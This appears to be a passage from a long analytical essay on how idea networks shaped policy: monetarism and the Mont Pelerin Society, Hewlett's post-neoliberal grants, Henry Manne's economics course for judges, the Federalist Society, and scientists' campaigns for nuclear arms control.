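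Jay was the son-in-law of James Callaghan, who became Labour prime minister in April 1976. That July Denis Healey, his chancellor, gave a figure of about 12 per cent for money supply growth over the financial year. In September Callaghan told the Labour conference that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession, in a passage Jay had helped to write. By the end of the year monetary targets were among the terms of Britain's loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government announced targets for the next four years.

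This chain of named people runs from a scholar, through an institute and a journalist, to a prime minister, much as Hayek had described. It is more complete than anything the Fabians had for the Education Act. Yet Healey did not believe in the theory. He wrote in his memoirs that he began publishing monetary forecasts, and calling them targets, to satisfy the financial markets. The pound was falling and he needed to borrow. West Germany's central bank had already adopted a target for 1975, and the IMF had asked Britain to limit credit in the late 1960s. Britain would therefore probably have had some kind of monetary target in 1976 even if the IEA had never opened. The IEA's books and Jay's articles may have influenced how Callaghan explained the policy more than the policy itself.

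In 1980–81 the money supply grew far faster than the 7 to 11 per cent the government had planned, and Friedman complained that ministers were using the wrong methods to control it. The government gave up its main money-supply target in the mid-1980s. Hayek had always thought Friedman's theory too crude.

Thatcher and her ally Keith Joseph were more sincere converts than Healey. A Hoover Institution essay sympathetic to the Society attributes their change of mind in the 1970s partly to reading Hayek, Harris and Seldon, and partly to watching the British economy. The two causes cannot be separated, since the state of the economy was also a reason to read Hayek.

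### How much did the Society cause?

Lists of members who held high office are the most common evidence of the Society's power, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Wikipedia's article *Mont Pelerin Society* names, among others, Ludwig Erhard of West Germany, Luigi Einaudi of Italy, Arthur Burns, who ran the American central bank from 1970 to 1978, and Geoffrey Howe, who abolished Britain's exchange controls in 1979. Einaudi was governor of Italy's central bank before the Society existed, and Erhard lifted most West German price controls in 1948, only about a year after its first meeting. Burns supported government limits on wages and prices, to Friedman's dismay, and presided over some of the worst inflation in American peacetime history.

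Both Wikipedia and SourceWatch also report that 22 of the 76 economic advisers on Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign were members. SourceWatch adds "including Anderson himself", which suggests that the count came from Martin Anderson, a senior Reagan adviser. The figure is plausible but unconfirmed, and checking it would require the campaign's roster and the Society's 1980 membership list. Even if it is right, most of the advisers were not members. Reagan had also been giving speeches against big government since the 1950s, so he may have chosen the members because they already agreed with him.

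Historians disagree about how united the network was. *The Road from Mont Pèlerin* (2009), edited by Philip Mirowski and Dieter Plehwe, describes it as a "thought collective", the Polish biologist Ludwik Fleck's term for a community that develops a common way of thinking through constant exchange. The book cites the meetings where members could settle arguments in private, and the think tanks and donors that carried the results to the public.

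Shearmur thinks the phrase began as a joke and became misleading. At the first meeting Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which the state would pay people on low incomes, and the economist Ludwig von Mises walked out after calling the others socialists. Popper favoured a guaranteed income and wanted to admit some socialists. Wilhelm Röpke wanted the state to protect small farmers. Businessmen fought with Friedman and Stigler over a pamphlet against rent control because it contained a sentence in favour of more equality. In 1972 Friedman suggested that the Society celebrate its 25th anniversary and then close, which the leader of a coordinated campaign would be unlikely to propose just before it succeeded. Plehwe now speaks of thought collectives in the plural.

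Angus Burgin's *The Great Persuasion* and Daniel Stedman Jones's *Masters of the Universe*, both from 2012, also find a divided movement whose ideas changed considerably over time. Stedman Jones gives luck and events a large role, and notes that the turn toward free markets began under Callaghan and Jimmy Carter, the Democratic president who put Paul Volcker in charge of the central bank in 1979 to bring down inflation. Alberto Mingardi, who directs a free-market institute in Milan, doubts that free markets triumphed, and argues in a 2019 book on neoliberalism that Western states remained large and interventionist throughout the period.

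Disagreement within the Society is weaker evidence against its influence than Shearmur's examples suggest, because a loose network can still matter a great deal. Kramer grants that nobody was in charge and thinks the movement would probably have failed if anyone had been. However, governments with few ties to the network also changed course, which does count against a large effect. China began to introduce markets in 1978, and France's Socialist government gave up trying to spend its way to growth in 1983, after repeated pressure on the franc. These cases suggest that the old policies would have lost support in Britain and America even without the network. It probably had more influence over which policies replaced them, and over the language of individual freedom that politicians used to defend the new ones.

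### The Hewlett Foundation's attempt to repeat it

Other groups have studied the Society for lessons, including effective altruists, for whom Kerry Vaughan wrote an account of it. Larry Kramer had more money to act on those lessons as president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a Californian charity with assets of about $10 billion. *Beyond Neoliberalism*, his 2018 memorandum to its board, suggested that the donors behind free-market ideas might deserve to be called "the single most successful example of effective philanthropy in history". Kramer was asking the board for money, so he had reason to rate the power of donors highly.

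Kramer argued that free-market thinking had run out of answers, as Keynesian thinking had by the early 1970s, and that its many critics had not produced an alternative. The Hewlett Foundation's *Economy and Society Initiative Grantmaking Strategy* (2020) states openly that the aim was "to replicate" what neoliberals and their funders had achieved. The foundation planned to start with academics and others who develop and spread ideas. It would support groups on the left and the right, let them disagree, and seek a new "common sense" about the economy before seeking particular laws.

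Hewlett's board approved $10 million for two years in 2018 and another $50 million for five years in 2020. In 2022 it added $35 million for research centres at four academic institutions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Academic Institutions Get $40 Million to Promote Rethinking About the Economy*. (Hewlett also supports the *Chronicle*.) The Harvard Crimson reported that $7.5 million of the $35 million went to a project led by the economists Dani Rodrik and Gordon Hanson. The three commitments total $95 million in four years.

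People close to the programme reached office much faster than Hayek's allies had. The historian Quinn Slobodian, himself a grantee, recounts in *The New Paradigm* (2022) that several contributors to a Hewlett-funded issue of the journal *Democracy* in 2019 had posts under President Joe Biden within two years. Heather Boushey joined the Council of Economic Advisers, and Jennifer Harris, who had run Hewlett's programme, joined the staff of the National Security Council. Lina Khan, a founding member of a Hewlett-funded legal network, took charge of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Slobodian called this "an astonishing success", but judged the record in office mixed because Biden's main spending bill had stalled in the Senate.

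Most of these people were already well known in Democratic policy circles, and a foundation looking for promising critics of free markets in 2018 would naturally have found them. Some of the policies also had other origins. Donald Trump had begun raising tariffs on China before Hewlett made its first grants, and the government's competition case against Facebook dates from his first term. *Liberal crisis machine* (Parmar, 2026), a hostile study from the left, concludes that the economic programme fared better than Hewlett's efforts to protect American democracy, partly because elite opinion was already moving towards economic competition with China. Hewlett also gave about $2.7 million to American Compass, a conservative think tank, between 2021 and 2024, and Parmar argues that such grants strengthened Trump's side.

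By Trump's second term, the phrase "post-neoliberalism" had spread well beyond Hewlett's grantees. In *Post-Neoliberalism is the New Centrism*, Slobodian describes a conference at Harvard where several hundred academics, think-tank staff and political operators from both sides took the end of neoliberalism as given. He agrees that current world trade policy and the US government's new stakes in private companies break with the past. But he sees little action against the power of technology companies and little benefit to workers. He also thinks the new movement lacks the shared hatred of socialism that held the old one together.

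Kramer himself told Inside Philanthropy's *Big Ideas, Big Giving* (2023) that the free-market era was ending but that ethnic nationalism or something like China's system might replace it. "We could fail, there's no question about it," he said. By 2026 his memorandum was eight years old, the same age as the Mont Pelerin Society when Fisher was just opening the IEA.

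## Law and economics, the Federalist Society and American judges

American federal judges hold their posts for life, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than one in a hundred decisions of the federal appeals courts. A campaign that changes what those judges find reasonable can therefore change the law without winning a vote in Congress. Henry Manne, a law professor, tried this from 1976 by teaching economics to sitting judges. The Federalist Society, which conservative and libertarian law students founded in 1982, tried mainly to influence who became a judge. Manne's course has left better evidence of cause and effect than anything the Fabians or the Mont Pelerin Society did, because researchers know which judges attended, when, and how they voted before and afterwards.

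### Henry Manne's course

Law and economics is the practice of assessing legal rules by their costs, their benefits and their effects on behaviour. Suppose a landowner could have spent $100 on a fence to remove a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected harm was $500, so a judge who reasons this way would call the landowner careless. The judge may also treat punishment as a price, which must be high enough to outweigh the expected gain from crime even after allowing for the chance of escaping arrest. This reasoning was ordinary economics, but the movement grew up around the University of Chicago with help from the donors who backed Hayek and Friedman, and its early scholars often used such reasoning against unions, environmental rules and antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and cartels.

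Manne had run summer economics courses for law professors before he set up the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami in 1974. Congress had recently passed a series of regulatory laws, and judges with no training in economics were hearing the resulting disputes. In November 1976 Manne held the first Economics Institute for Federal Judges at a resort in Key Largo, Florida. Butler (1999), a former director of the Center who calls Manne a mentor, says in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* that Manne knew no federal judges beforehand. Manne invited every federal judge, paid all their expenses and admitted them in order of application, partly so that nobody could accuse him of picking judges to suit his donors.

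He hoped for 25 judges and got 19. The next year he cut the course from two and a half weeks to two, and from then until the late 1980s he had more applicants than places. By 1990 about 40 per cent of sitting federal judges had attended, and almost half of all federal judges had by the time the original course ended in 1998. Attendees included Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. A successor course still runs, according to Econlib.

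The teachers at the first course included Milton Friedman and Armen Alchian, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, the best-known Keynesian in America. Manne told them to sit at different tables at meals to steer the conversation towards economics. Samuelson used to say he was there for ideological balance, but he lectured on investment and free trade, and when judges asked which of Alchian's ideas he rejected, he had little to say. George Priest, another instructor, said that a liberal economist teaching supply and demand was "hardly dangerous". The course was therefore less balanced than its list of teachers suggested, though it taught nothing that most economists would have called wrong. Robert Carter, a judge who considered the lecturers' social views "Neanderthal", returned for two more courses and credited them with teaching him that social good has a cost.

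Companies and conservative foundations funded the Center. Manne once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust in his appeal, and all eleven gave. In 1980 the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors to the Center, many of them frequent litigants in federal courts, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*. That summer a judicial ethics committee allowed judges to attend such courses if they disclosed the value of the gift and the sponsors had no related case pending or likely. Manne had meanwhile agreed to use only foundation money for the judges' direct expenses. Corporate money still covered the Center's overheads and its other courses, so the separation was partly a matter of accounting. According to Butler, Manne believed the committee's ruling brought in judges who had been nervous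 about going.

### Comparing judges with their earlier selves

The main study of the course is *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*). It matched the attendance records to about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

Ash and colleagues looked at how each judge changed after the course, compared with judges who attended in other years. They did not use judges who never attended as the comparison, because future attenders already used more economic language than colleagues on the same court before the course.

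Suppose, to take invented numbers, that judges A and B sit on the same court. A takes the course in 1980 and B in 1984. Before 1980 both vote against government agencies half the time. Over the next three years A does so in 65 per cent of cases and B in 52 per cent. B's rise of 2 points reflects whatever was affecting the whole court, such as new laws or a change in the national mood. A rose by 15 points, so the estimated effect of the course is 13. The study makes this kind of comparison for every judge at once, using an equation that in simplified form is:

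outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before it) + error

The first term removes lasting differences between judges, such as party, and the second removes anything that affected all of a court's judges in the same year. The estimated effect is γ. Courts assign most cases roughly at random, so A and B should have received similar kinds of cases.

The method would give misleading results if judges tended to sign up just as their opinions were changing anyway. The waiting list reduces this risk, since a judge who had recently become keen on markets might have had to wait for a later session. Two checks are also reassuring. Republican appointees were slightly more likely than Democratic ones to attend, but not more likely to attend early. Among judges who had not yet attended, those who would go soon wrote and voted much like those who would go later.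 Attendance dates were still not randomly assigned, and Ash and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some judges timed their attendance.

They first tried to measure economic language by counting phrases such as "transaction costs", but most opinions contained none. They then used software that learns from a large body of text which words appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary was to a list of law-and-economics terms.

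### What changed after the course

The table gives the main estimates. "Short run" means within about six years of the course for appeals judges and five for trial judges, who pass the sentences.

| Outcome | Short run | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | up 0.36 standard deviations | up 0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | up 16 points | up 17 points |
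| Conservative votes in a small sample of economic cases | up 30 points | up 5 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Conservative votes in other cases | up 6 points (not distinguishable from zero) | up 3 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Prison sentences after conviction | up 6 points | up 5 points |

The effect on language was larger before 1987, at about half a standard deviation, when the ideas were new to most lawyers. It may have disappeared later because other judges learned the same ideas, rather than because the first judges forgot them. The comparison judges took the same course a few years later, and younger colleagues had encountered economics at law school.

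The result for agencies is the most relevant to policy because it covers bodies such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Environmental Protection Agency, which early law-and-economics scholars had singled out. The short-run estimate is about 16 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 29. A rise of 16 points is hard to take literally, because the study's own summary statistics show judges voting against these agencies 87 per cent of the time, which leaves the average judge only 13 points to rise. Either the true effect is smaller or the measure captures something other than its name suggests.

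The effect on sentencing was harder to predict, because the course said little about criminal law and economic reasoning could support longer sentences, which may deter crime, or shorter ones, because prison is expensive. The rise was 8 points for non-drug crimes. For drug crimes it was under 5 points and not distinguishable from zero. Ash and colleagues connect this difference with Friedman, who liked to begin his lectures by calling for the legalisation of drugs. But the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ. The sentencing result also depends on judges who attended in the 1990s, and Butler says Friedman stopped teaching the course after its first few years.

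### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people exposed to a message, among those not already convinced, whom it changes. It allows a comparison between a judges' course and a newspaper subscription or, in recent experiments, a conversation with a chatbot. The formula is:

persuasion rate = 100 × (change in outcome ÷ change in exposure) ÷ (1 − starting share)

Ash and colleagues used their smallest estimate for conservative votes in economic cases, a rise of 0.05. Everyone who attended the course counts as exposed, so the change in exposure is 1. Before the course, judges cast 46 of every 100 votes in these cases in a conservative direction, so 54 could become conservative. The course changed five of those 54, which gives a rate of 100 × 0.05 ÷ 0.54, or about 9 per cent. For comparison, Ash and colleagues cite rates of 11.6 per cent for the effect of Fox News on Republican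 voting and 19.5 per cent for that of a ten-week *Washington Post* subscription on Democratic voting.

They used the same 0.05 to estimate how much the course contributed to the courts' move to the right. About 40 per cent of appeals judges attended, so the course raised the conservative share of all votes by 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. That share rose by 0.2 between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the rise.

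Both figures are much less certain than they look. The 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07, so the data fit anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 19. The short-run estimate of 0.30, which comes from only 800 votes, would give a persuasion rate of 56 per cent. An early draft, which The Intercept reported in 2018, attributed 28 to 42 per cent of the shift to the course. The calculation also counts only the votes of judges who took the course. After taking it, they wrote 28,720 lead opinions in the appeals courts by 2005, and later appeals decisions cited those opinions more than 300,000 times, so a change in the judges' reasoning could have spread widely. But most of the opinions would presumably have reached the same result without the course, and nobody has estimated how many would not.

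### How far to trust the results

Some evidence suggests that judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended, which would be expected if a change of mind led them to the course. This earlier trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, but the jump after the course remains.

The results are more sensitive to weighting. The main estimates give each judge's year equal weight, whether the judge heard two relevant cases or twenty. When every case counts equally, the short-run effect on agency votes falls from 16 points to about minus 1, and the effect on language becomes small enough that it could be due to chance. Ash and colleagues attribute this to courts hearing more cases in the later years, when the course had less effect. That is plausible, but the main estimates still measure how much the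 typical judge changed. Weighting cases equally comes closer to measuring how much the law changed, and by that measure the evidence from the appeals courts is weak. The sentencing result holds under both weightings.

Although Manne had stressed antitrust to his corporate donors, the study found the least evidence of an effect there. The short-run sample has only 313 votes, so the estimated rise of 1 point has a margin of error of about 30 points in either direction. A 2022 version of the paper still listed laxer antitrust enforcement among its findings, but the published summary does not. A 2017 draft also reported that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had taken the course, but the final version finds little evidence of this. Ash and colleagues were right to drop claims that later checks did not support, and the three remaining findings deserve more confidence as a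 result.

Cao (2020), in *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court*, applied the method to trial courts. She found no significant effect of the course on judges' written opinions, though she thought her data too limited to detect one. Judges who had attended law schools with many law-and-economics scholars did use more economic reasoning, and those who used more of it ruled for business more often. These are correlations, but they suggest that the movement may have reached more judges through ordinary legal education than through the two-week course in Florida. The Supreme Court had begun to adopt Chicago's reasoning on antitrust by 1977, in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*, too soon for Manne's first 19 students to have contributed much to the change.

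### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with local politicians covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Unlike Manne's course for judges, the experiments used random assignment. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs when they heard them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but on average did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

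In the other, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to an information session at the municipalities' national convention. Attendees heard that reminder letters are a cheap way to get more taxpayers to pay, and received a printed summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, municipalities whose officials had attended were 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33 per cent increase, which implies that about 30 per cent would have used them anyway. By the formula above, the persuasion rate is 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 per cent.

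This is cleaner evidence than the judges' study, and it shows that a single meeting can change what officials do more than a year later. But reminder letters cost little, offend almost nobody and bring in revenue. The mayors learned one useful fact, whereas Manne wanted judges to adopt a way of thinking that would affect cases he could not foresee. Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information may explain why some governments fail to adopt good policies. That explanation is weaker where officials already know the arguments and disagree about values.

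### The Federalist Society

Steven Calabresi, Lee Liberman and David McIntosh were among the students at Yale and the University of Chicago who started the Federalist Society in 1982, in law schools they thought were overwhelmingly liberal. Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia, who both joined the federal appeals court in Washington that year, advised them. The Olin Foundation, which also funded law and economics, was an important early donor. The Society set up chapters in law schools and later among practising lawyers, and regularly invited liberals to its debates. Many members favoured originalism, the view that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when it was adopted.

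The Society takes no official position on cases, bills or nominations. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles argues that this restraint was a strength, because it kept libertarians and social conservatives in the same organisation and left members free to act elsewhere. He contrasts the Society with the law firms that business had funded in the 1970s to fight regulation in court, which achieved much less. The Society's founders had jobs in Ronald Reagan's administration within a few years of starting it, and Liberman helped to choose judges for the first President Bush.

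Membership also became a credential. Republican presidents had often appointed judges who disappointed them. David Souter, whom George H. W. Bush put on the Supreme Court in 1990, soon began voting with its liberals. A lawyer who had spent years at Federalist Society events was a safer choice, because other conservatives had come to know the lawyer's views. In 2005 conservatives objected to George W. Bush's nomination of Harriet Miers, whose legal views they hardly knew. Miers withdrew, and Bush chose Samuel Alito, a member of the Society. In 2016 Leonard Leo, its executive vice-president, helped Donald Trump draw up a public list of possible justices. The three justices Trump appointed in his first term all had ties to the Society, and in 2022 they voted to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion nationally.

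Amanda Hollis-Brusky, in *Ideas with Consequences* (2015), adapts Haas's theory of epistemic communities to the Society and traces arguments from its conferences into briefs and Supreme Court opinions on guns, campaign finance and the limits of federal power. One of the first clear successes came in 1995, 13 years after the Society began. In *United States v. Lopez*, the Court struck down a federal law for exceeding Congress's power over commerce, which it had not done since the 1930s. Hollis-Brusky also argues that the Society gives conservative judges an audience whose good opinion they value, which discourages them from drifting left.

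This is a good chain of people and texts, with dates, but it is weakened because the people at the end of it were often at the beginning too. Scalia held his main views before the Society existed and would probably have written similar opinions without it. Chance also played a large part. Two of the three Supreme Court seats Trump filled were open because Scalia died in February 2016 and Ginsburg in September 2020, and Scalia's was still open only because Senate Republicans had refused for most of a year to consider Barack Obama's nominee.

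### Changing minds and changing personnel

A before-and-after study of judges, like the one on Manne's course, would find no effect from a network that transformed the courts only by influencing who was appointed. For example, a court might have ten judges who each side with agencies 60 per cent of the time. If a president replaces five of them with Society members who do so 40 per cent of the time throughout their careers, the court's average falls to 50 per cent, though no individual judge has changed.

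We also cannot attribute the whole ten-point fall to the network, because that depends on whom the president would otherwise have appointed. If they were conservatives from outside the Society who would have sided with agencies 45 per cent of the time, the court's average would have been 52.5 per cent without the Society, which would then account for only a quarter of the fall. The best evidence would therefore come from shortlists, vetting memoranda and the records of nominees who lost out. Comparing members with other judges is less useful. In a 2009 study, Nancy Scherer and Banks Miller found that appeals judges who belonged to the Society voted more conservatively than those who did not, but the Society may have made them more conservative or simply attracted judges who already were. The difference hardly matters to a president choosing a judge, because membership helps predict votes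 in either case.

Manne's course and the Federalist Society may also have reinforced each other. Ash and colleagues identified 170 federal judges as members of the Society. Among Republican appointees, those who had taken the course were about 9 percentage points more likely to be members. Trial judges who had taken it were also more likely to be promoted to an appeals court, but only under Republican presidents. The course may have made these judges more conservative or helped Republicans notice those who already were.

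Selecting judges requires an ally in the White House and usually a friendly Senate, whereas Manne could teach appointees of either party in any year. Selecting judges also gives the president no control over what they do once appointed. In May 2025, after a trade court ruled against many of his tariffs, Trump attacked Leo by name and complained that the Federalist Society had given him bad advice about judges.

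## Nuclear scientists and arms control

Hayek planned for a long wait, but the physicists who built the atomic bomb thought they had about ten years before other countries caught up. From 1944 to 1946 they campaigned for international control, under which a world body would own or police bomb materials, but they failed. From the late 1950s a partly different group of physicists and strategists asked for limits on particular weapons and got several treaties.

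### The warning of 1945

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and open talks on controlling it. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but he had mostly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history to draw lessons for newer technologies such as AI.

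The fullest early warning came in June 1945 from seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the Secretary of War that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. The United States could not monopolise the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some. A larger stockpile would not bring safety, because an enemy could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off together. The scientists concluded that safety depended on an international agreement, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning might destroy the trust an agreement needed. They proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United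 Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that even leaders who thought an agreement hopeless should wait to reveal the bomb, because revealing it would start the arms race.

Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to take much longer, and as late as 1948 he compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The scientists were less reliable on politics. They wrote that the only obstacle to an agreement was a lack of trust, not a lack of desire for one, but later evidence about Stalin contradicts this.

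Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Nine days later the committee advising President Harry Truman on the bomb reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using it, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The committee's own panel of physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, had just advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, so officials who wanted to use the bomb could cite scientists too.

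### The scientists' movement and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby, give interviews and make speeches, while colleagues in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most of the scientists opposed a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and they got their way in August 1946, when Truman signed an act that put it under a civilian commission. But the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on the campaign for civilian control than on analysing American plans for international control.

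Frightening Americans about the bomb did not persuade most of them to support sharing it. In September 1945, about 70 per cent opposed giving other countries the secret of how to make it, although 90 per cent expected those countries to have their own bombs before long.

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers including Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. Oppenheimer taught the others atomic physics and then wrote most of their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The advisers thought inspectors alone would miss cheating, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, leaving safer activities to national governments. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would have a large advantage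 if the agreement collapsed. It would also do advanced research, because the advisers feared that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The plan relied on Oppenheimer's mistaken belief that "denaturing" reactor fuel, by mixing in another isotope, would make it useless for bombs.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the advisers and rewrote their proposal. Under his version, countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946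 as "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and that the veto stay.

On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals by ten to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the plan failed.

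### Why international control failed

Baruch is the easiest person to blame. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before he decided whether to continue negotiating.

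Yet a better negotiator would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's papers in which he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised its absence. He probably wanted to look reasonable while work on his bomb went on, rather than to compromise. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his either. The Americans had demobilised much of their army and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

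Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet plants to bomb, a problem that no wording could solve. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. They think only very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945, might have led to an agreement. Their argument is persuasive, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

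Less than a year after Hiroshima, the US government had formally adopted a version of the scientists' plan. By that measure, they had done better than the Fabians or the Mont Pelerin Society ever did. But many of the plan's supporters in government backed it only as long as they didn't have to give anything up for it, and the Soviet Union, whose agreement it needed, did not want it.

Oppenheimer gradually lowered his aims. In 1949 he and other government advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb and lost. He then worked on managing nuclear risks instead of disarmament until the government revoked his security clearance in 1954. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but owns no mines.

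### Arms control as managed deterrence

Members of the second campaign assumed that nuclear weapons were here to stay. Its main centres were Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had founded and largely paid for. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter showed that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out that when both sides are this vulnerable, each has a reason to strike first because it fears that the other will. Both are safer if each can be sure of retaliating after an attack, because then neither gains by going first.

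This reasoning led to some odd conclusions. Missiles hidden in submarines were good for both countries, whichever one owned them, while a system for protecting cities could be dangerous. Suppose that each country has 1,000 missiles and that a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them. The victim can still retaliate with 100, which is enough to deter the attack. Now one country builds a defence that can shoot down 100 missiles. A full attack would still get 900 through, so the defence offers little protection if the country waits to be hit. But if the country strikes first, its enemy has only 100 missiles left to fire back, and the defence stops them all. The other country will therefore see the defence as preparation for an attack. It may build another 1,000 missiles, so that 200 would survive a first strike and 100 would get through the defence, and the first country may then enlarge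 its defence.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between possible enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. By that definition, a treaty could succeed even if it left thousands of weapons in place.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that these people formed an epistemic community, the kind of expert network Haas described in the same issue of *International Organization*. In Adler's account, they created the shared understanding on which Soviet-American arms control rested. They had unusual freedom to do this because no two nuclear powers had fought a war, so leaders had to rely on the small group's abstract theories and models, which seemed scientific. Friedman's inflation forecast could be publicly proved wrong within a few years, but deterrence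 theory faced no such test, which made it easier to spread and harder to correct.

Ideas about arms control soon reached the White House. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) lists McGeorge Bundy, Jerome Wiesner, Walt Rostow and Abram Chayes among the participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. All four joined John F. Kennedy's administration in 1961, Bundy as national security adviser and Wiesner as science adviser. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that September. Kennedy, a Harvard graduate and former senator from Massachusetts, would probably have hired some of them anyway, but they also brought their ideas about nuclear weapons into his administration.

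A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* as an example of experts influencing powerful institutions, and calls the community it describes similar in many ways to the effective altruism community.

### Persuading the Soviet side

A treaty needed Soviet support as well as an American consensus. Scientists from both sides met mainly at the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, paid for the first conference, which brought 22 people to his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about security. Wiesner and Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before they took office. Pugwash later led to a smaller Soviet-American study group, with the Ford Foundation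 funding the American side.

Missile defence is the best test of whether these meetings changed anything, because the Soviet position reversed. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet delegates were unconvinced, and their government was already building a defence around Moscow. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were the problem. A year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on both kinds of weapon. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site.

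Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1983 letter from a committee of Soviet scientists to their American counterparts. In it, the committee recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that simple countermeasures would defeat missile defences, which would only provoke an arms race. The committee was writing fifteen years later and wanted the Americans' help, so it had reason to overstate their influence.

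Evangelista found an earlier document in a Russian archive, a September 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences among Mikhail Millionshchikov's papers. The draft credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Millionshchikov was a leading Soviet member of Pugwash and was reporting to the body that supervised its work, so this too is a participant's claim. The draft's account of how Pugwash worked is more believable. According to the draft, the meetings were valuable because the participants knew the subject and could inform their governments unofficially.

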